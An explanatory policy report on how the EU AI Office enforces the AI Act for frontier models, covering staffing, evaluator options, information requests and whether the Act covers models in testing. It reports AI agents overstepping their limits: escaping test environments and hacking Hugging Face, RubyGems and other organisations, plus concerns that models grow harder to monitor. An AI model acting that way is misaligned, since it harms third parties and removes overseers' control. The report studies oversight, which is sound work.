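Critics also care about verifying providers' claims, which the Office could fail to do even with twice the legal staff. In November 2026, three AI policy non-profits, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They therefore want the EU to be able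 to check, for instance, evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

### The UK has more people and less power

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. As of August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, which makes it roughly six times the size of the AI safety unit. It began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. (More recent UK figures may well be different, and the British sum was start-up funding, so the budgets aren't strictly comparable.)

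The institute has avoided most of the Commission's hiring problems. It can pay more than typical civil service jobs do and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its founders kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

But the institute has no power to make a company give it access. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. The AI Office has the power to compel access, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* gives this as one reason to take a job there. The difference may be smaller before a model's release, because the Act generally exempts testing done at that stage.

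A bigger institute without legal powers can do excellent work as long as companies cooperate, and it learns a lot from that work. The Office needs enough expertise of its own to know what to ask for when companies don't cooperate.

### Who would do the testing?

Office staff are the simplest choice. They work only for the Commission, they can connect what they find in one model with what other providers have reported, and their knowledge stays in the Office at least until their contracts end. But the safety unit has only about 40 people, who also have to read documentation, follow up incidents and talk to providers. A few long evaluations at once could occupy most of the technical staff.

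ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could take on some of the cybersecurity testing. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, and in September *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported that it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA has no power of its own to evaluate models under Article 92, although the headline describes these tests as the first AI Act checks. As a cybersecurity agency, it is also not suited to testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

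The Scientific Panel's 60 members outnumber the safety unit, and the Commission can appoint them as evaluators. The Commission says their fields include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. Appointing them would quickly solve part of the expertise problem, but they are outside advisers with two-year terms, so the Office would still lack a standing workforce. Some also know more about AI's effects on society than about testing models. Providers have a reason to object to them as evaluators, because the panel also issues alerts.

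Contractors could bring whole teams and their own testing tools. The Office has already sought technical help on AI safety through a 2025 tender. Specialist firms can also pay their staff more than the Commission can, which avoids one of the main hiring problems.

Independence is harder to secure. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. One reason is that people usually learn to evaluate frontier models by working for the companies that make them, or with access those companies choose to give. If the Commission excludes everyone who recently had a contract with a provider, it may lose the people who know the models best. If it doesn't, providers can complain that a rival's consultant is inspecting them, and the public may wonder whether the evaluator hopes for more work from the industry. Even with contractors, the Office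 still needs technical staff to specify the tests and judge the quality of the results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The Office is now considering a deeper form of access called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It will hold an online workshop on the idea in January 2027.

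This is attractive because evaluators could see what a company does before it releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times found that enforcement was unclear in this case because the Act exempts testing before release. Someone with access to internal models, monitoring systems and incident records would be much more likely to notice such a problem than someone who tests the finished product for a few weeks.

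Most of the practical questions are still open. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, the Office asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It also asks what they could publish and on what grounds a provider could redact it. Evaluators' qualifications are hard to check because confidentiality agreements cover much of their past work. The Office suggests that a regulator might grade evaluators, and raises cooling-off periods and rotation as possible safeguards. Rotation makes sense because people who spend a year inside a company may start to adopt its views, but it requires more evaluators, and there are already too few.

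It is also unclear whether companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. The Commission needs legal grounds for each Article 92 evaluation, so a permanent presence would probably depend on the provider's consent. Anthropic may be willing. According to Martino Lena, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. But a company can go back on a voluntary commitment, and the providers that most need watching may be the least likely to make one.

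Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. If the EU employed these teams, this would largely solve the problem of evaluators depending on the industry for their income, but it would make the staffing problem worse. Teams of five at eight companies would need 40 people, as many as the whole safety unit has now. Articles 91 to 93 also do not provide for permanent teams, so the EU would need new legislation or agreements with the companies, most of which are American.

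Martino Lena argues that access and extra experts would not be enough, because evaluators often have to judge models against standards that the providers set themselves. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, assuming the model could have done the task had it not refused. This choice is cautious and defensible, but another company could choose differently and its results would look better. Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points where providers make such judgments, so that it can compare and challenge them.

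This objection applies most to reviews of a company's own tests. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Office can design the tests and decide in advance how to treat a refusal. But the Office needs technical staff who understand the models and have the authority to make these decisions for the Commission, and it can't get such staff by hiring a contractor.

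## What has the Office done with its powers since August 2026?

So far, the Office has enforced the rules for models by sending formal requests for information, the first in August 2026 and more in the autumn. By early December, four months after the Office's powers began, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a decision demanding access to a model, or formal proceedings against any provider.

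### The August requests

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

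Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, gives the fullest account of the questions. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they secure their models and physical infrastructure, mainly to stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It didn't send these questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

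Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

Reports differ on which companies received which questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reports that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies and the copyright questions followed later. Euractiv's version seems more likely, since probably fewer than 30 companies have frontier models. The Reuters story also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the Act sets that ceiling for banned practices, not for model providers.

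The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received information requests. They are in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), and Virkkunen later confirmed that they included Chinese companies. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

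The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on someone else's model. It may need them because providers have little reason to volunteer unfavourable information when they answer the Office's questions.

### The incidents

After OpenAI agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, other developers disclosed similar incidents. On 31 July, two days before the Office's powers began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

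In an earlier escape, in May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI did not report the escape to the Commission, and the Commission has acknowledged that the AI Act required it to, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). This acknowledgment is the closest the Commission has come to saying publicly that a frontier developer broke the Act's safety rules. It has not announced a penalty, possibly because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers in May.

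### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, Virkkunen held a special meeting with the Scientific Panel. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Virkkunen named both companies in an interview that InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) summarises.

She raised the subject again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, this time without naming the companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) quotes her as listing security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She listed the same topics in August, so she was probably describing the August requests. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic directly to the summer's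 hacks, so the Office may have sent these two companies extra questions.

Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Gaps in voluntary disclosures can't justify a compliance evaluation, so the Office needed formal answers before it could begin one on that ground.

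The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and worried that many incidents go unreported. The panel then helped write the next round of questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

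By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answer affects how far the Office can trust the other answers, because a company can only count the escapes it notices. If its monitoring gets worse, its incident count could fall while the problem grows.

The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions neither a qualified alert nor an evaluation. The AI Board, which the Office must consult before evaluating a model, met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the meeting doesn't mention a consultation. The next meeting is due in early March. None of this rules out a confidential evaluation, since the Office could consult the Board between meetings.

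### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

All these incidents happened during testing, which the AI Act largely does not regulate. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exception for real-world testing is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that gets out by accident.

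Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and Gori told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

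The Commission considers that providers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act offers some support for this, since the duties to assess risks from development and to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can both arise before training is finished.

A supporter of Scannell's view could reply that the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market. When a provider releases a model, it would have to show that it had dealt with the risks from development. A model that stayed in the lab would never come under the Act. This reading is coherent and gives weight to the definition. The Commission's reading does more to prevent harm, but the Commission has to explain how the duties can apply to an unreleased model when the definition seems to exclude it. The EU courts haven't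 ruled on the question.

An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a lab. The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to an impact on the EU market, but it doesn't provide that a model enters the Act's scope by causing harm.

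The two readings have very different consequences for an evaluation before release:

- If unreleased models fall outside the Act, the Office can't use Article 92 on them. It would have to wait for the release or examine an older model that is already on the market.
- If the Act covers the whole life cycle, the Office could demand access to a model with systemic risk while the provider is still training or testing it.

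Under the official's compromise, the Office would intervene only after an escape, not during testing, so it would lose most of the preventive value of the Commission's own interpretation.

The Office can avoid some of this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so it can ask how they manage risk and security for those models. Their answers will inevitably include some information about how they run tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. Signatories have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

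Effective measures are harder to find. Withdrawing a model from the market does little if the model was never on the market, and Pandit pointed out that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that the Office might restrict models' internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

Some members of the European Parliament want to close the gap through liability law instead. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member who was a lead negotiator on the AI Act, about the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Existing product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent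 the escape.

### Complaints about the pace

According to Uuk, Axel Voss said on a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes this quickly, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The criticism came from an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and a member of her party.

Benifei thinks the Office already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Office could obtain access, run independent evaluations and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. He also said the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise "to act immediately". Uuk called the August requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

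In their November open letter, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA want more than verification capacity. They ask the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026, as models gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities and attacked European IT systems after escaping control.

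The Commission had already responded to similar criticism. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In October, Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the whole life cycle of models, denied that it was outdated, and said she was assessing the companies' replies.

Most of this doesn't answer Benifei and the letter's signatories, who say that the Commission should use the Act, not that the Act is too weak. Virkkunen gave a better answer in the interview that InternetUA summarises. She said that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified people, experience and time. That is a reason not to rush an evaluation, but it also supports Benifei's demand for more expertise.

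It is reasonable for the Office to read the replies before it demands access. But it has less excuse for waiting where it suspects a systemic risk, because suspected risk is a separate ground for an evaluation. The same companies have powerful models on the EU market, and the Office could evaluate those without resolving the dispute about testing.

### How quickly did the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act?

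The same Commission department enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, so the first year of that enforcement is a useful comparison. The duties for those platforms began in late August 2023. The Commission sent X a request for information that October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December, just under four months after the duties began. It didn't fine X until December 2025.

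Another case moved at a similar speed. On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent questions about generative AI to eight services, including Bing, TikTok and X (Agence Europe, *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*). About nine weeks later, it sent Microsoft a legally binding request about Bing, giving it ten days to comply (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

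By this standard, the AI Office is somewhat slow, but not unusually so. It sent its first requests only three weeks after its powers began, and sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic within about 13 weeks of those requests. The Commission had opened proceedings against X by this stage, but the Office has not opened any.

The comparison is rough, though. Much of what a platform does is visible to anyone with an account, so the Commission could start building a case against X from public posts. It can't learn much that way about a model's hidden capabilities or what happened inside a company's test environment. The Commission also didn't have to argue about whether X was on the market. Formal proceedings are a less useful milestone under the AI Act, because the Office can evaluate a model before opening any.

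The Commission was also more open about its work on platforms than it has been about AI. It named all eight services it questioned in March 2024, but has named only a few of the AI companies it has questioned since August. The Office may therefore have made more progress than the public record shows.
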